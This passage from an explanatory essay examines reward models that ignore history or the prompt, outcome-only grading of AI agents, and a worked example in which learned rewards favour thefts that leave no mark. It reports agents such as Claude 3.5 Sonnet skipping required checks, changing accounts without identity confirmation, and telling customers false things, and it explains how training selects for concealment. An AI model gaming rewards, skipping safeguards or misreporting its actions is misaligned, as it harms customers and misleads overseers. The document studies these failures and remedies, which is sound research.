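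The other experiment used the scratching task, in which a scratch counted only if the point of contact had moved far enough since the previous contact. The reward model received the necessary information, including some from the previous step, but didn't learn the rule even with more data or a larger network. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. As with the bit *k* in the treasure task, something outside the reward model had already applied the rule. Without that input, the network failed to combine several facts, each of which mattered only in certain circumstances. Memory was not the difficulty, since the previous step was part of the current input.

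### When the prompt hardly affects the score

Reward models for language models score a response to a prompt, the text the user sent. How good a response is can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from two datasets used to train a leading reward model and replaced the prompts with others from the same data. The reward gap, the difference between the two responses' scores, stayed centred on its original value.

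Mao and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. Almost every training example has its own pair of responses, and the loss falls whenever the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. A model can lower the loss by learning what chosen responses look like, without using the prompts. It would need the prompts only if the same responses appeared with different prompts and different labels, which rarely happens.

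To measure the problem, they divide each reward gap into a prompt-free part, d, and a remainder that depends on the prompt. They choose d so that

average over prompts of σ(gap − d) = 1/2, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the gap is 3 after the first and 1 after the second. Then d is 2, because subtracting 2 leaves remainders of 1 and −1, and σ(1) and σ(−1) average to 1/2. If the gap is 3 after both prompts, d is 3 and both remainders are 0, so the gap doesn't depend on the prompt.

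One remedy is to postpone training on pairs with a large prompt-free gap, which the model can already rank without the prompt. This raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights from 72 to 82 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

They also created training data in which the preferred response depended on the prompt. They took response pairs from an existing dataset, added an instruction such as "Give a response that is as short as possible" to the prompt, and reversed the label where the instruction required it. After the usual training on both the original and altered examples, a small model scored 46 percent on RewardBench, against 52 percent after training on the original examples alone. It had learned to favour the responses people originally rejected, regardless of the prompt. With the remedy, it scored just under 52 percent. All of these scores are close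 to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the prompt swaps.

The prompt comes before the response, so if we treat the response as the present state, the intended rule is history-dependent and the model seems to neglect the past in favour of the present. The results then fit the current-cue claim. They don't support the short-memory claim, because the prompt is still in the model's input when it produces the score.

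The comparison with past events has limits, though. Both responses in a training example answer the same prompt, so the prompt alone can never explain why people chose one of them. The model may make little use of the prompt for that reason, and not because it came earlier. When people compare an honest purchase with a theft, the histories differ and can explain the choice, so training pushes a reward model more strongly to use them. A reward model should also keep some of its preference when the prompt changes, since a clear and polite response is usually still better than a confused and rude one.

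Several other remedies address shortcuts in the response:

- Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise rewards that correlate with features such as length and tone.
- Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, rewrite the chosen response without changing its meaning, and give an example less weight if the rewriting greatly changes the reward gap. This raised one model's accuracy on the hardest part of a benchmark from 41 to 50 percent. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the method doesn't directly discourage a model from ignoring it.
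- Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a second network to reconstruct the intent of the prompt from a response. They use its errors to steer the reward model toward responses that fit the prompt, which raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2 to 86.8 percent.

The last of these three comes closest to what a history-dependent value requires, because it rewards a connection between the response and what came before it.

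### Grading the result or the whole episode

Many tests of AI agents grade only the final result, such as whether a customer service agent leaves the right entries in a database. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that under such grading, an agent that bypasses authorisation or invents a confirmation gets the same score as one that follows every required step. The paper calls the first agent's result a corrupt success. These tests apply a state-based grading rule to a history-dependent procedure.

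In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) measured how often this happened in simulated customer service. Their tool extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check every step of a run against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of the 58 runs in which it got a perfect score for the outcome.

Most of the violations were minor. Across all of this model's runs, 449 of 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. More seriously, Claude skipped a required check 30 times, and another model, o4-mini, changed accounts seven times without first confirming the customer's identity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the figure of 48 out of 58 is weak evidence of how often current agents break rules. But the grading would still give a better agent full marks when it broke a rule without changing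 the result.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests whether language models can detect such violations. It uses pairs of runs that end with exactly the same message to the customer. In one pair, both agents refund the correct amount, but only one first checks whether the customer is eligible. Each of the 200 faulty runs of this kind was made by changing one step in a faultless run.

A language model with 14 billion weights judged the runs. When it received only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the faultless originals just as often, because its input was the same in both cases. A detection rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with the false alarm rate on matching faultless runs.

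When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 faultless ones. The instruction mattered as well as the input. When the model received every step but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged every refund made for the wrong amount or without the eligibility check, but only 38 of the 100 runs in which the agent had looked up the wrong thing.

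The judge that checked the agent's steps often missed false statements in its reply. In some runs, the agent followed the procedure but then told the customer something false, such as that it had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of four such invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, whether or not they were faulty. Both judges were fairly small, older models, so current ones may do better.

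Even a complete list of steps may not contain the relevant history. In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) gives the example of asking whether an employee could have known on March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. An agent that finds a report from March 12 may answer "yes", but the employee could not have read that report by March 5, even if the customer was likely to leave. To catch the mistake, a judge needs to know when each document appeared and who had access to it. In one of Flynt's case studies, two leading language models scored an answer at least 0.85 out of 1, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. Flynt's method, which compares the agent's recorded actions with explicit rules about evidence, scored the same answer zero.

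### Knowing a rule and rewarding it

Mohammadi's pairs test whether a model can distinguish two histories when asked, not whether a reward model's score depends on history. A language model may be able to explain why a stolen bicycle should go back to its owner, while a reward model built from it gives the thief the highest possible score.

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that converts its internal activity into a single number. Training fits that number to people's choices and draws on the language model's knowledge only where doing so reduces the loss. The reward model in Mao and colleagues' prompt-swap experiments was built from a language model that could follow prompts, but its reward gaps hardly depended on the prompt. So if a model correctly answers questions about two stories with the same ending and different pasts, that shows it knows the concept,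 but not that it would score the stories differently or that an agent trained on its scores would behave differently.

A reward model built from a capable language model should still benefit from what the language model knows. If the language model already represents who owns the bicycle, the reward model needs to learn only that ownership matters, so it may need fewer examples of theft than a network trained from scratch. Similarly, training them to copy statements helped Qin and colleagues' transformers learn to form questions.

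### Thefts that leave no mark

Suppose people watch 1,000 full episodes in which an agent has to get a bicycle. The agent buys it in 980 and steals it in 20. The viewers score each purchase 1 and each theft 0. Fifteen of the thefts leave a broken lock in the final scene, and the other five leave no visible mark.

A state-based reward model receives only the final scene, so the best it can do is predict the average label for each kind of scene:

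| Final scene | Purchases | Thefts | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, no broken lock | 980 | 5 | 980/985 ≈ 0.995 |
| Bicycle, broken lock | 0 | 15 | 0 |

If any reward above 0.5 counts as approval, this model agrees with people in 995 of 1,000 episodes, so it is 99.5 percent accurate. A test on 200 new episodes of the same kind would contain one unmarked theft on average, and testers might overlook that one error. But the model gives an unmarked theft the same reward as an honest purchase.

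An agent trained to maximise this reward will choose whichever of the two is easier. Suppose that buying the bicycle costs the agent 0.3 in time and money, and stealing it costs 0.1:

| What the agent does | Learned reward minus cost | Intended reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bicycle | 0.695 | 0.7 |
| Steals it and leaves a broken lock | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Steals it and leaves no mark | 0.895 | −0.1 |

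The best policy under the learned reward is to steal without leaving a mark. Once the agent does this every time, the reward model's accuracy on the agent's behaviour is zero. The original figure of 99.5 percent was correct for a set of episodes in which unmarked thefts were rare. The learned reward also discourages thefts that people could easily notice afterwards, so training selects for concealment as well as theft.

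The agent doesn't need to plan any of this. If each random episode has a 0.5 percent chance of being an unmarked theft, the chance of at least one in 1,000 episodes is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning then makes the behaviour more frequent because it earned more reward.

A reward model that receives the whole episode could learn the intended rule, but it might not. The broken-lock rule explains all but five labels. By the description-length account, correcting for those five costs about

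5 × 7.62 + 980 × 0.0073 ≈ 45 bits,

so a bias toward simple functions favours the broken-lock rule if the rule about theft takes over 45 bits more to describe. With 10,000 episodes in the same proportions, the threshold rises to about 450 bits.

This prediction assumes that the mark is easier to learn than the event, that exceptions are rare, and that the agent benefits from finding them. It doesn't assume that networks generally favour the present, which would conflict with the evidence from imitation learning and fully visible games. Tien and colleagues observed the last part of the process when robots trained on an accurate reward model learned behaviour that the model had wrongly scored highly. Their tasks involved no theft or other moral judgement, so applying the result to human values is an inference.

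### When the prediction fails

The prediction fails if the final scene always contains an accurate record of what happened, such as a reliable register of owners, and the agent cannot alter that record. An agent that could alter it could steal by forging an entry, and the final scene would not show the theft.

It can also fail when the past is easier to read than the present, as it was for the robot that washed the cups. The reward model might receive a written log with the entry "took the bicycle without paying", while the broken lock appears as only a few pixels in a photograph. Even then, the model might learn a shortcut, such as approving any episode with a payment in the log. That rule depends on history, but it gives the wrong answer if the agent pays with someone else's card.

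As with the lamp and the key, people can also add training examples on which the two rules disagree. Here, those examples are pairs of episodes with the same final scene but different pasts. Random sampling provides few of them. In the example, only about 1 percent of randomly chosen pairs would pair an unmarked theft with a purchase.

Limited optimisation can also prevent the failure. Developers often penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour, and the strength of this penalty is usually written as β. If the agent can freely change how often each kind of episode occurs, the best policy multiplies each original probability by e^(net reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An unmarked theft earns 0.2 more than a purchase, so the share of unmarked thefts, which started at 0.5 percent, becomes:

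| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of unmarked thefts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 22% |
| 0.02 | 99% |

A strong penalty therefore keeps the thefts rare, but it also limits how much the agent can improve in other ways. The penalty is also unreliable. Tien and colleagues penalized a robot for moving away from the training data, using a network to estimate the distance, and performance got worse because the robot could exploit that network too.

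Finally, people can label new episodes after the agent's behaviour has changed. Suppose they label 1,000 episodes from the trained agent, all of them unmarked thefts. The broken-lock rule now has 1,005 exceptions instead of five, so training should push a reward model with memory to learn about theft. A memoryless model can only lower its reward for every scene without a broken lock, from 0.995 to 980/1,985 ≈ 0.49. Purchases and unmarked thefts still earn the same reward, and stealing is still cheaper, so the agent keeps stealing. New labels also help only if people watch the theft itself. If they watch only the final scene, they will approve the thefts too.
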